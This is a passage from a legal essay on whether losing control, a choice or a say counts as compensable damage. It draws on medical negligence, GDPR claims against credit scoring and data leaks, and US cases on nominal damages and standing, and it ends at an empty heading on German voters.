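Israeli judges then considered the idea in a case outside medicine. Tnuva, the country's leading milk distributor, added silicone to its long-life milk to stop it frothing. According to Keren-Paz, the company knew that silicone was prohibited, left it off the label, and later ran an advertisement falsely denying that the milk contained it. The Supreme Court allowed consumers to bring a class action in 2003 and held Tnuva liable for the misrepresentation in 2011. The judges suggested that even consumers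 who would have accepted the silicone might have a claim, but in the end they awarded compensation only for drinking something that people would have refused.

After *Daaka*, Israel's Supreme Court gradually widened the protection of autonomy over the objections of a minority of judges, but the narrower approach later became the majority view (Weisenberg 2016). As Keren-Paz reads the cases, the prevailing position now seems to be that a claimant who recovers for a bodily injury cannot also recover for lost autonomy.

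### Genetic affinity instead of autonomy

A couple in Singapore had a son through IVF in 2007 and went back for a second child. In January 2010 the clinic fertilised the mother's egg with a stranger's sperm. The clinic's parent company later pleaded guilty to breaching its licence, because staff had processed two semen samples at once and not thrown away the pipettes after each step. The parents noticed that their daughter's skin and hair did not look like theirs, and tests confirmed that the husband was not her father.

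The mother sued for the cost of raising the girl, whom the court called Baby P. The trial judge rejected the claim because the mother would have had a second child, and expected to pay for that child's upbringing, even if the clinic had used the right sperm.

On appeal, the Singapore Court of Appeal also refused to award upkeep costs as such or to treat lost autonomy as damage. Some of its reasons resemble Nolan's, including the vagueness of the idea. It also pointed out that making a passenger wear a seat belt interferes with their autonomy but makes them safer, and it could not see what there would be to compensate. But the court did award the mother damages beyond those for pain and suffering, because it held that she had lost "genetic affinity", the biological tie between parents and children and the social meaning families attach to it.

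The judges rejected a fixed sum like the one in *Rees*. They thought it would be inconsistent to protect people's individual plans and then pay everyone as though their plans were the same, and they had no comparable awards to base a figure on. Instead they awarded the mother 30 percent of the cost of raising Baby P. PILA's *‘Genetic affinity’ found to be grounds for damages in negligence action* (2018) explains that the court used upkeep costs because it had no other standard for setting an amount, although those costs were not the loss itself.

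Naming a specific interest made the loss easier to prove. Judges may disagree about whether someone has lost autonomy, but a blood test can show that a man is not a child's father. It also limits who can claim, because a passenger who has to wear a seat belt has not lost genetic affinity. But it does not settle how much the loss is worth. If other judges used the 30 percent formula, a family that spent S$1 million on a child would receive S$300,000 and a family that spent S$200,000 would receive S$60,000, and it is hard to believe that the richer family's genetic tie was worth five times as much.

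By recognising only the narrower interest, the court also seems to have protected something that people choose, rather than their power to choose it. If a couple who need donor sperm choose a donor and the clinic uses a different one by mistake, they lose their choice as completely as the mother in Singapore did. But they lose much less affinity, or none, because the husband was never going to be the child's genetic father. The court left open whether a woman in Rees's position, whose child is related to both parents, could bring a similar claim. Purshouse (2017), in *Autonomy, Affinity and the Assessment of Damages*, agrees with the refusal to compensate lost autonomy but sees problems with genetic affinity too.

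### What the claimant would have chosen

Keren-Paz thinks judges reach inconsistent results because they use "autonomy" for three different injuries. He distinguishes them mainly by what the claimant would have chosen.

- In type 1, the person would have agreed and has lost only the chance to say so. On Justice Or's view of the facts, Daaka is an example.
- In type 2, the person would have refused, and ends up in a situation that they themselves consider worse. Rees is an example, and so are the Sikh wedding guests who ate egg.
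- In type 3, the person loses autonomy because of some other injury that the law already recognises, as when a careless surgeon blinds a patient. Ordinary damages already cover this.

Ending up with something you would have refused is normally worse than missing a chance to agree to something you would have accepted, so it should normally lead to higher damages. Keren-Paz argues that the House of Lords did the reverse. Rees became a mother against her will and got £15,000, which he finds shocking. Chester, whom he counts as someone who would have agreed eventually, was entitled to damages for partial paralysis, probably a far larger sum. If judges want a fixed sum for cases like Rees's, he suggests £150,000 to £200,000.

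His classification of Chester is less certain than he suggests, because the trial judge could not determine whether she would eventually have had the operation. If there was a real chance she would never have had it, she may have lost more than an opportunity to agree. Justice Strasberg-Cohen's method would suit that uncertainty better than awarding either full damages or none. But the House of Lords would have given Chester full damages whatever the chance was, so most of his complaint stands.

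Keren-Paz also compares Rees with men whose stored sperm a Bristol hospital trust negligently destroyed. In *Yearworth* (2009), the Court of Appeal allowed them to claim for distress because the sperm was property they had left in the trust's care. Keren-Paz argues that the men's real loss was the choice to become fathers, so judges should have treated them like Rees, who lost the choice not to become a mother. He expects their awards to be far higher than hers and considers this unfair to women.

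### Distress, life plans and lost control

A sceptic could accept every one of these awards and still deny that losing control is a harm. The men in Bristol claimed for distress, Chester for nerve damage, and Rees for a life she had not planned. The sceptic could say that "loss of autonomy" is just a dignified name for being upset or having an important plan ruined.

Keren-Paz replies that a genuine injury to autonomy has three elements, none of which is distress. The person must lose a meaningful choice that they had the right and the ability to make. They must end up worse off, which he calls harm to their "reliance interest", as the Sikh guests did once they had eaten egg. And the result must be irreversible. An Israeli class action over food labelled kosher for Passover illustrates the last element. The seller knew that a rabbinical authority had doubts about the food. Customers who ate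 it before learning of those doubts could claim for the injury to their autonomy as well as the price, while those who found out in time could claim only for the price. Both groups may have been equally angry, so anger does not explain the difference.

He concedes more to the point about life plans. He borrows the philosopher Diana Meyers's distinction between programmatic autonomy, which concerns how people want to live, and episodic autonomy, which concerns what they want at a given moment. He would concentrate compensation on choices that express someone's deeper values or significantly affect their life. This doesn't concede the whole argument to the sceptic, because how bad it is to lose a say depends on what the say was about, just as losing a house key is worse than losing the key to a bicycle lock.

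Keren-Paz's best argument against the sceptic concerns men in the *Yearworth* group who would probably never have had a child from the stored sperm. The trial judge thought they could not recover for personal injury, apart from psychological injury, unless the chance of a child had been better than even. Keren-Paz would compensate any man who stayed infertile, because he lost the option of trying, even if he would never have used it and so lost very little besides control. Businesses pay for options they may never use, and Keren-Paz sees no reason why the option to become a parent should be worthless until somebody proves they would have used it.

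The requirement of a meaningful choice also limits who can claim. In another Israeli case, officials denied a company a hearing, refused to renew its import permit and gave it a misleading reason. The refusal was valid, and a hearing would not have changed it, but the Supreme Court still awarded the company compensation for lost autonomy. Keren-Paz thinks this was a mistake because the decision belonged to the officials, so the company had no choice to lose. The same reasoning would defeat the housing applicants' claims, since they never had the power to grant their own applications. The sister whose brother secretly answered her post has a much stronger claim. Every invitation was hers to accept or decline, so she lost a real choice each time, even though he always answered as she would have.

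### Why these losses could be proved

Each of the medical claimants could point to one decision, such as whether to have a biopsy or another child, and a court could ask what they would have chosen. The decision also clearly belonged to one person. When twins in Northern Ireland sued because a health trust had used sperm from the wrong donor, the courts rejected their argument that having a different skin colour from their parents was damage. The twins could not have claimed a lost choice either, because any choice of donor was made before they existed.

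Each case also had one defendant, or a few who worked together. The mother in Singapore never found out which careless act had mixed up the samples, but she could sue the clinic, its parent company and the two embryologists, and they admitted liability. Each claimant lost the ability to choose at a single moment, which in Chester's case came on Monday 21 November 1994.

Tnuva's many customers bought milk on different days, but each purchase involved the same company and the same omission from the label, so a court could deal with their claims together. The housing applicants could name the city as the defendant, but they could not identify the day its officers stopped deciding.

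## The same view in data law: lost control over data and automated decisions

The judges in the medical cases had to work out whether a lost choice is damage, but in European data protection law, legislators had already addressed the question. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people rights over information about them. Its preamble lists "loss of control" over that information among the kinds of damage that a data breach can cause. Germany's highest civil court valued such a loss at about €100 in one large case, while the EU's court has been more cautious.

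### What a claimant has to prove

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" from an infringement to compensation. Recital 85, in the preamble, lists loss of control over personal data alongside identity theft, financial loss and damage to reputation. Recitals guide judges in reading a law but create no rights. Since 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has repeatedly held that a company that mishandles data does not automatically owe money to everyone affected, although recital 85 read alone could suggest that it does.

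In *Österreichische Post* (2023), Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies. It linked one man to a particular party, and he took offence, although the company never passed the guess on to anyone. He asked for €1,000. The CJEU held that a claimant must prove not only an infringement but also damage and a causal link between the two. But it barred national courts from requiring the damage to be serious.

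*Agentsia po vpisvaniyata* (2024) dealt more directly with lost control. Bulgaria's company register had published a document online that showed a woman's identity number, address and signature, and would not remove them. The CJEU held that losing control over data, even for a limited time, can count as damage without any further tangible consequence. The woman still had to show that she had actually suffered such damage.

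In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank employee sent a message about a job applicant's salary demands to the wrong person, who knew the applicant and forwarded it to him. The CJEU held that fear or annoyance can count as damage if the claimant shows that the infringement caused those feelings and their negative consequences.

The court brought these rulings together in the CJEU's *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026). In March 2023 a man living in Austria, whom the judgment names only as TC, signed up for the newsletter of a family-run German optician. Thirteen days later he asked to see the data it held about him, as the GDPR allows. The optician refused, citing reports that he did this to many companies in order to claim compensation, and he demanded €1,000. The CJEU held that Article 82 also covers damage from a refused request. It confirmed that non-material damage includes losing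 control over one's data and being uncertain whether anyone has processed it. A claimant now has to prove that:

- the company or public body infringed the GDPR;
- they actually suffered damage, however small, and this damage is something other than the infringement itself;
- the infringement caused the damage, and their own conduct was not its determining cause.

Claimants do not have to prove that misuse took place, but those who rely on a fear of future misuse must also show that the fear is well founded in their circumstances.

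The last condition could defeat TC. The CJEU reasoned that if he gave the optician his data to manufacture a claim, his own decision caused the loss of control and he gets nothing. This rule presumably applies only to people who aim to create a claim, because everyone who joins a newsletter hands over data voluntarily. The optician also has a separate defence, since a company can refuse even a first request as abusive if it proves that the person was not trying to find out how it used their data. A record of similar claims against other companies can help to prove this if other evidence supports it. The CJEU left the local court in Arnsberg to decide what TC had intended.

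### The German guide figure of €100

Six weeks after *Agentsia*, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a huge leak of Facebook data. Strangers had fed phone numbers into a tool for finding friends and matched them to users' profiles, and in 2021 the results for about 533 million people appeared online. On 18 November 2024 the court held that even a brief loss of control can be damage. A claimant does not have to show any further noticeable consequence, according to the summary in LG Bamberg's *Immaterieller Schadensersatzanspruch infolge der Mitteilung eines automatisiert berechneten Bonitätsscores* (2025). ("LG" stands for Landgericht, a regional court, and "OLG" for Oberlandesgericht, the higher regional court that hears appeals from it.)

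The Federal Court suggested about €100 for a user who had lost control of this data but suffered no other harm. It suggested that judges could set the amount by considering how sensitive the data is, who received it, how long the loss of control lasted, and how much effort or expense it would take to regain control, for instance by changing a phone number.

This partly answers Nolan's objection that nobody can measure lost autonomy, because a new phone number has a price. But nobody can replace their date of birth or medical history, so the method gives no figure for the data people would probably most want back. Small sums also add up, since about six million of the Facebook users were in Germany and claims of €100 from all of them would total €600 million.

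The court kept to this line in February 2025, when it ruled on the case of a federal civil servant whose employer had wrongly let officials of the state of Lower Saxony handle personnel files. The court treated those officials' duty of confidentiality as relevant to the amount of compensation, not to whether there was damage. This is about as close as German law has come to compensating lost control alone.

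Two other decisions from that year are weaker evidence. In January, the Federal Court considered the case of a customer whom a company had sued for €542 and reported to SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. She counterclaimed for €6,000, and the court left the appeal court's award of €500 unchanged (Omnilex, 2025). In May, it considered the claim of a man who wanted at least €10,000 because a creditor had reported him to SCHUFA too early. He said the report had had massive economic consequences (Omnilex, 2025). A negative credit report can lead to a refused loan or a damaged reputation, so neither case is about loss of control alone.

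### Whether lost control is the damage or its cause

Suppose the Facebook leak exposed two people's phone numbers. One worries about fraud every time the phone rings, and the other forgets about the leak. The Federal Court would compensate both, and the worried one could receive more. If lost control is only a cause of damage, rather than damage itself, the one who forgot should get nothing.

The CJEU's case law offers support both for treating lost control as damage in itself and for requiring that it affected the person. Recital 85 lists lost control beside identity theft and financial loss, both of which people can suffer without noticing, and *Agentsia* requires no further tangible consequence. In *Brillen Rottler*, the CJEU held that non-material damage "encompasses" loss of control, which makes it a kind of damage. But the court also requires the claimant to have "actually suffered"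 the damage. This might mean only that the data really did escape, or it might mean that the escape must also have affected the person.

The CJEU's treatment of fear somewhat supports the stricter reading. If losing control were always enough, a claimant who had lost it would not need to prove a well-founded fear as well, except to get more money. But some frightened claimants cannot prove they lost control. For example, someone whose tax return went to an old address may never find out whether anybody opened the envelope, and fear is then the only damage they can point to.

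The Federal Court seems right that lost control counts as damage. Its reasoning is weaker when it moves almost automatically from a leak to damage, because the CJEU insists that the two are different. The lawyer Jürgen Hartung goes further in an article listed in the bibliography dblp, arguing that the German approach is incompatible with the CJEU's requirements.

Infringement and damage are hardest to distinguish when a company refuses to tell people what it knows about them. The refusal is the infringement, and the damage is that they do not know. It is difficult to separate the two unless the uncertainty affects the person in some way.

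German courts have continued to award compensation without such an effect. On 3 February 2026 the higher regional court in Dresden ruled on tools that Meta, Facebook's owner, uses to collect data from other companies' websites. According to a notice from IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, the court reasoned that the resulting loss of control can make users feel they are under comprehensive surveillance. This justified compensation even for a user who had suffered no psychological harm, and users did not have to prove that they had visited the websites concerned. The ruling makes sense if the damage is the surveillance itself, but if the damage is the feeling, the court was compensating people for what a typical user might feel. Six weeks later the CJEU repeated that claimants must show what they themselves suffered.

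### Article 22 and credit scores

Losing control over data differs from losing a say over a decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR addresses. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision can infringe this right whether or not it is correct. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Where the article applies, people have the right to have a human review the decision, to put their side and to contest the result, as the German consumer federation vzbv (2026) summarises.

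SCHUFA keeps records on more than 68 million people and uses them to calculate how likely each person is to pay their debts. It argued that it made no decisions, because the bank or shop that receives the score decides whether to do business with the person. In December 2023 the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the other company's choice depends decisively on it. OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) explains that the ruling was meant to stop companies from avoiding Article 22 by splitting a decision between them.

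A decision falls outside the article if a human reviewer has a real choice about it. OLG Nürnberg requires someone who answers for the substance of the decision, has the information and competence to make it, and could depart from the software's result. A reviewer who simply adopts a recommendation does not count, but one who only picks out implausible results does. This is close to the difference between delegating and ceding. The housing officers who approve every file unread would fail the test, while officers who skimmed the files for obvious mistakes would probably pass it.

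### The refused loans in Bayreuth

In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a woman sued SCHUFA after lenders had refused her a series of consumer loans between December 2022 and October 2023, often without giving a reason. She had typically applied for €2,500 or €3,000. The judgment covers 19 enquiries that SCHUFA had answered with a score. She told the court that she felt like a leper, unable to get a loan, overdraw her account or pay in instalments, but that it had not affected her health so far.

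The court presumed that the scores had been decisive, because lenders pay for them and because in mass lending it would be highly unusual for anyone to take another look after a bad report. SCHUFA could have rebutted this presumption but offered no evidence of how its customers reached their decisions. The woman still had to show that particular lenders had refused her. The court went through SCHUFA's list of enquiries with her one at a time, and she withdrew some of them.

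It found that SCHUFA had infringed the GDPR in two ways. People could correct the data used in a score, but they could not ask for a human to intervene in the scoring, give their side or contest the result. SCHUFA had also failed to explain which data had raised or lowered her score, and by how much.

The court accepted that lenders might well have refused her even if SCHUFA had followed the law, so it did not compensate her for the refused loans. It awarded €3,000 for the powerlessness of being subject to automated processing without knowing which facts count against her or how she ought to behave. The court reduced the sum because of the likelihood that lenders would have refused her anyway, but it still found that she had suffered damage. In *Lumba*, Lord Dyson had treated the same kind of likelihood as a reason to award £1.

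The court anticipated the objection that the woman was compensated for distress and that lost control was only its cause. It held that her powerlessness was more than a passing mood and had concrete effects on her quality of life and mental health. That is in some tension with her own evidence that her health was unaffected. The fact that she did not know how to behave is better evidence of lost control, because it would have been true even if she had stayed calm. If she did not know what was lowering her score, she could do little to raise it. The court also ordered SCHUFA to tell her, for each piece of data, what her score would have been without it. This would give back some of the control she had lost, which money could not do.

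The size of the award is harder to defend. LG Bayreuth based it partly on the number of infringements, but the Federal Court had held in the Facebook case that repeated infringements against the same person may not increase compensation, because compensation is meant to make up for damage, not to punish. Each refusal may have made the woman feel more powerless, but the court did not give that as a reason. The €3,000 award comes to about €158 for each of the 19 enquiries, which is not far from the Federal Court's €100. She also had to pay three-quarters of the costs because most of her other claims failed, which may have used up much of the award.

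A month earlier, LG Bamberg had awarded a man €1,000 without relying on powerlessness. He said he had repaid loans for almost 30 years, but since 2022 banks had refused him. SCHUFA gave him a basic score of 9.91 out of 100. The court held that sending banks scores calculated in breach of Article 22 was a loss of control and therefore damage. It considered this worse than the Facebook leak because the Facebook users had entered their data themselves, whereas SCHUFA had calculated the man's score unlawfully. The score also affected his ability to take part in economic life, which the court counted as a further reason.

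Calling this a loss of control over data is somewhat odd, since the man had never controlled his score. He lacked any say in how SCHUFA judged him, which makes his complaint more like the housing applicants' than like that of someone whose phone number has leaked.

SCHUFA said it would appeal against both judgments, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. Bavaria's official database lists an appeal in the Bamberg case but no outcome, and it lists no appeal in the Bayreuth case.

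### Bavarian courts that disagreed

A man in Nuremberg also had a basic score of 9.91 and was awarded nothing. The LG Nürnberg-Fürth held in *Reine Scorewerterstellung und -weitergabe stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung dar* (2025) that creating and sending a score does not infringe Article 22 unless the recipient relied on it decisively in the particular case. SCHUFA's records showed that it had sent no score to either of the two banks he complained about, because he was already on a public register of debtors.

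OLG Nürnberg announced that it intended to dismiss his appeal. The court reasoned that lenders also look at income and assets, which SCHUFA does not know, and that they learn more from a recorded default than from a statistical score. It placed the burden of proof on the man and saw no reason to make SCHUFA explain how banks decide, because SCHUFA knew no more about their decisions than he did.

This leaves claimants to prove what part a score played in a lender's decision, which is very hard. In LG München II's *Rechtmäßigkeit automatisierter Bonitätsscoreerstellung* (2025), a man had tried to buy a virtual-reality headset on credit. The lender told him in its refusal letter that it had made an automated decision under Article 22. He still lost his case against SCHUFA, because the letter did not show whether the lender had received a SCHUFA score or what part the score had played. A claim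 against the lender might have gone better, since Article 22 binds lenders too, but PayTechLaw notes that people had so far sued only SCHUFA.

The most recent of these Bavarian rulings is OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), another notice that the court intended to dismiss an appeal. The claimant had only a vague suspicion that a low score was the reason they didn't get a flat, and the court pointed out that a landlord may prefer a tenant who offers more rent. It cited similar decisions by the higher regional courts in Munich and Hamm. Appeals from the regional courts in Bayreuth and Bamberg also go to OLG Bamberg, though not necessarily to the same judges, so the awards from those two courts look vulnerable.

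Much of this disagreement is about evidence. LG Bayreuth inferred from ordinary lending practice that the scores were decisive, while the higher courts wanted proof that a score had been decisive in each refusal. Those courts did not decide whether losing a say in the decision would count as damage for someone who could supply that proof.

The Federal Court has since taken up the question of proof. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the court set aside the judgments in four cases about how fully SCHUFA must explain its scores and sent the cases back to Dresden. According to Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026), the deciding question is whether a company's decision about a contract depends decisively on the score. Hesse's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) points out that SCHUFA does not have to provide more information for now, but that the court strengthened consumers'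 position on proof. Although the cases concerned information rather than compensation, a claimant under Article 22 has to prove the same decisive influence, so the higher regional courts' strict approach is less secure than it was.

Legislation could change the outcome without settling the argument about harm. A German bill would have given credit scoring its own legal basis in a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. It failed to pass before the parliamentary term ended, but the governing parties then revived the idea. In February 2026 the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) welcomed the aim of the new draft but complained that the draft left the law uncertain and banned any use of address data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 so that companies could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have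 made it.

Either change could make more automated decisions lawful. A person refused a loan by an automated decision would be just as powerless as the woman in Bayreuth, but could not claim compensation under Article 82 without an infringement.

### Hacked phones, browsing data and misdirected letters in England

English judges have accepted loss of control as damage in one kind of claim and rejected it in another. In *Gulati v MGN* (2015), journalists at Mirror Group Newspapers had listened to people's voicemail for years. The High Court awarded eight victims between £72,500 and £260,250 each. The Court of Appeal upheld the awards and agreed that the victims could be compensated for losing control over their private information as well as for distress. Alan Yentob, a BBC executive, received £85,000 although his claim involved no published article.

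Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, tried to extend this reasoning to data protection. He sued Google on behalf of more than four million iPhone users, alleging that it had secretly tracked their browsing in 2011 and 2012. He sought damages for loss of control, without trying to show that any user had lost money or felt distressed. His lawyers suggested £750 each, about £3 billion in total.

In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Lord Leggatt held that the Data Protection Act 1998 compensated people for damage caused by a breach, so the breach itself did not count as damage. Even if lost control had counted as damage, the court would have needed to know what Google had done with each person's data, since some users might have lost almost nothing.

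The CJEU draws a similar distinction between infringement and damage, but Lord Leggatt was interpreting the 1998 Act, not the GDPR, and that Act had no equivalent of recital 85. The voicemail victims in *Gulati* relied on a tort that protects control over private information as such, whereas the statute Lloyd relied on compensated only for consequences. The landowner and the uninformed patient differ in a similar way.

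The GDPR did apply in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), where a pension administrator had mailed Sussex police officers' statements to out-of-date addresses. The High Court allowed only 14 of more than 400 claims to continue, because the other officers could not show that anyone had opened their letter. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, holding that officers could claim without proving that a stranger had read their details or that their damage reached any threshold of seriousness. This is more generous to claimants than *TransUnion*, where people had no standing if no lender had seen their alerts.

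But the officers claimed for fear of what might happen to their information, and the Court of Appeal, like the CJEU, required that fear to be well founded. An officer whose envelope was returned unopened would find it hard to show that the fear met this test.

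## The view that being denied a say is an injury whatever the result

In disputes over data, judges usually asked claimants to show what a breach had done to them. In public law, which governs how the state treats people, judges have sometimes treated a lost vote, a missed hearing or an unlawful decision-maker as an injury even when the outcome would have been the same, though they have been much less willing to award compensation for it.

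### A refused vote in Aylesbury

The constable, William White, refused to accept Matthew Ashby's vote for Aylesbury's members of Parliament, according to British History Online's *The first parliament of Queen Anne*. By most accounts the candidates Ashby supported won anyway. Ashby sued White, and in 1703 three of the four judges rejected his claim, partly because he had not shown any damage.

Chief Justice Holt dissented in *Ashby v White*. According to the extract in *Records of Judicial Cases (1691-1710)*, he thought it irrelevant whether Ashby's candidate had won, because Ashby had the same right either way and White had stopped him from using it. Holt's best-known line in the case is that every injury "imports a damage", even if it does not cost the victim a farthing. He compared the case to trespass, which also needs no proof of loss. He answered the worry that every excluded voter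 would sue by saying that if people multiply injuries, lawsuits must multiply too.

The House of Lords reversed the decision, though probably not because Holt had persuaded it. Chief Justice Roberts of the US Supreme Court has pointed out that the case was part of a quarrel between Whigs and Tories, and Sampsell-Jones (2024), in *The Myth of Ashby v. White*, argues that the accepted account of what it decided is wrong. Many later judges in England and America still adopted Holt's rule.

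Holt treated a breach as damage more or less by definition, which would not persuade a sceptic. But voting is a difficult case for the sceptic. Suppose a candidate wins by 1,000 votes after officials turn away 900 of her supporters. She would have won with their votes too, so on the sceptic's account none of the 900 lost anything, which is hard to believe. Each of them was entitled to a share in the decision, and even for people who do vote, that share almost never changes the result.

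### One dollar for a missing hearing

In January 1974 a Chicago school principal saw a pupil named Jarius Piphus passing another boy what looked and smelled like a marijuana cigarette. The school suspended him for 20 days. A few months earlier, another Chicago school had suspended Silas Brisco, a sixth-grader, for wearing an earring, which his principal took as a sign of gang membership and Brisco called a symbol of black pride. Neither boy got a proper hearing. Both sued, and Piphus returned to class after eight days and Brisco after 17.

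In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much schools owed boys they had suspended without proper hearings, if proper hearings would have led to the same suspensions. By then, nobody disputed that the schools had denied the boys due process, the fair procedure that the U.S. Constitution requires before the state takes away someone's liberty or property. The appeal court had wanted to award substantial damages without proof of distress.

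Justice Lewis Powell rejected that. Someone may feel no distress about a missing hearing, or may not know that the procedure was defective until a lawyer explains it. A pupil's distress may also come from a suspension he deserved. Powell would compensate anyone who could prove that the lack of a hearing caused distress. Without that proof, if the suspensions were justified, each boy would get no more than one dollar.

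The pupils had a good reply, which Powell dealt with in a footnote. They argued that even if they had broken the rules, a hearing would have let them ask for leniency, and nobody could know what that would have achieved. Powell assumed that the trial court could estimate this when it decided whether the boys would have been suspended anyway. This assumption is more plausible for a 20-day penalty that the school called "usual" than for decisions that depend on persuading someone to make an exception. The applicants in the housing office lost the chance to argue for an exception, and it would be hard to reconstruct what each might have said.

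Powell called the right "absolute" because it doesn't depend on whether the person has a good case. But he justified awarding the dollar by the importance to society of observing fair procedures, which has little to do with what Piphus himself had lost. In the rest of his reasoning, he treats a hearing mainly as protection against mistakes.

Eight years later Powell applied the same approach to freedom of speech. Edward Stachura, a teacher in Memphis, Michigan, had spent six weeks teaching his seventh-grade class about human reproduction from a textbook the school board had approved. The school suspended him, and he sued. The trial judge told the jury that, on top of the usual damages, it could award compensation based on the "value or importance" of the constitutional rights at stake. In *Memphis Community School District v. Stachura* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that juries could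 not award damages on that basis. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Rejects Damages in Rights Cases* quotes Powell calling such awards "an unwieldy tool" for making officials obey the Constitution.

Votes may be an exception. In *Carey*, Powell conceded that *Ashby* and an American case from 1919 appeared to support substantial damages for a lost vote alone. In *Stachura*, he explained such awards as compensation for the particular vote a person had been unable to cast, not for the value of voting in general. Jurors could estimate that intangible loss from their own experience, he reasoned. On that explanation, losing a say in one election can itself be compensable damage.

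It is unclear why a vote should differ from a hearing, since Piphus also lost something particular. Perhaps it is because a voter helps make the decision, while Piphus would only have been heard by the person making it.

### What a dollar is for

Nominal damages give the winner almost nothing, but historically they had practical uses. English courts once had no general procedure for declaring who was in the right, and a neighbour who diverted a stream for 20 years could acquire a right to the water. By suing for a trivial sum, the owner could get a court to confirm the boundary or the water right before it was too late. Lawyers also called nominal damages a peg to hang costs on, because an award could decide who paid the legal costs.

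In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a claim for one dollar was enough for a lawsuit to continue. Chike Uzuegbunam, an evangelical Christian, was discussing his faith and handing out leaflets at a public college in Georgia when an official told him he could do so only in two zones, which made up 0.0015 percent of the campus, and only with a permit. He got a permit, but about 20 minutes after he started speaking, an officer stopped him because people had complained. After he sued, the college dropped the policy and argued that there was nothing left to decide.

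Eight justices disagreed. Justice Thomas, who would dissent in *TransUnion* three months later, relied on Holt and on American judges who had followed him. He wrote that a claimant whose right is violated gets nominal damages by default until they prove a larger loss, not as a "consolation prize" for failing to prove one. He argued that without nominal damages, the law would protect small financial rights but provide no remedy for many violations of voting rights and due process.

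Roberts, dissenting alone, thought that a dollar would not change Uzuegbunam's situation. In his view, the judges would only be announcing that Uzuegbunam had been right about the law, which the Constitution does not allow federal courts to do. Thomas replied that if Uzuegbunam had wasted a dollar on bus fare to the speech zone, he could undoubtedly have sued for it. That is a good answer to any objection about the amount, but it does less to show that a dollar repairs the loss of a chance to speak.

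The ruling is also narrow, because it concerns only whether a dollar counts as a remedy. A claimant still has to show a personal injury, so the 6,332 people in *TransUnion* whose alerts went to no lender could not have got into court by asking for a dollar each. Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but agreed with Roberts that a defendant should be able to end such a case by accepting a judgment for the dollar, without any ruling on whether it broke the law. That would be a poor result for claimants who mainly want a court to find that the state denied them a say.

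If the housing applicants had a constitutional right to a hearing and the city had violated it, the *Carey* rule would limit damages for the 9,520 people with correct decisions to $1 each, or $9,520 in total. A city could easily pay that and keep denying hearings, although an American court could also order it to hold them and to pay the applicants' lawyers.

### The wrong decision-maker

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, began proceedings against Axon, a police equipment maker, after it bought its closest competitor. One of the commission's own judges would normally have heard the case first. Axon argued that such judges were unconstitutional because they were too well protected from dismissal. Only a separate board could approve their removal, and the president could not freely dismiss that board's members either.

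In *Axon v. FTC* (2023), which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Kagan held that Axon could take this argument to an ordinary court immediately, without waiting for the commission to rule. She reasoned that having to appear before an unlawful decision-maker was a "here-and-now injury", and that Axon would have had the same complaint even if it had won before the commission. An appeal court could later cancel a bad order, but it could not undo the hearing.

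This comes very close to saying that it matters who decides, whatever they decide. But the justices were deciding which court should hear the challenge, and they did not rule on whether the in-house judges were unlawful. Kagan also stressed that the expense and disruption of a long proceeding would not justify going to court early. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), shareholders wanted to reverse what an official with unlawful job protection had already done, and the Supreme Court required them to show that the protection itself had caused them harm. Facing the wrong decision-maker therefore seems to count as an injury mainly while someone can still stop the proceeding.

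If the law required an officer to decide housing applications, a family could make a similar complaint about software that decided them instead. The family would do better to complain while its application was pending than after it received the right decision.

### A candidate who expected to win

Illinois counts postal ballots that arrive up to two weeks after election day, provided voters sent them in time. Michael Bost, a congressman who had won his previous election with 75 percent of the vote, sued because he thought this violated federal law. He did not claim that the late ballots were likely to favour his opponent. In *Standing in and after Bost*, Richard Re calls the lawsuit "the most fascinating standing case in some time".

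In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), five justices held that Bost could sue simply because he was a candidate. Roberts, who had dissented when the Court let Uzuegbunam sue for one dollar, wrote that candidates "suffer when the process departs from the law", whether they win or lose. If a state chose its winner by tossing a coin, he argued, both the favourite and the long shot would lose the chance to compete for people's support. Similarly, if officials extended a 100-metre race to 105 metres, some runners would benefit, but all of them would lose the chance to win the race they had entered.

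The race is the better example because the same runner might well win at both distances, whereas a coin toss would often change who wins. But Roberts did not rely on the process alone, since he also argued that an unlawful count makes the public doubt the winner's legitimacy. Even a sceptic would recognise a damaged reputation as a further loss.

Justices Barrett and Kagan agreed that Bost could sue, but only because he had to pay people to watch the count for two extra weeks. The majority objected that this reasoning would let a candidate sue if he paid his poll watchers a penny, but not if he used volunteers. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, thought Bost could not sue. She wrote that if Illinois was breaking the law, every voter had lost a fair process too, and that elections exist for voters more than for candidates. Lee (2026) reports in *Court holds that all candidates can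 challenge rules governing vote counting* that Jackson saw no real difference between Bost's claim and the claims by ordinary citizens and taxpayers that the court has almost always rejected.

Jackson was right that voters have at least as much at stake as candidates. This could be a reason to let voters sue too, but she concluded that such complaints should be handled through politics. Ashby did not have this problem because White had turned him away personally.

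### German voters and the emptied vote

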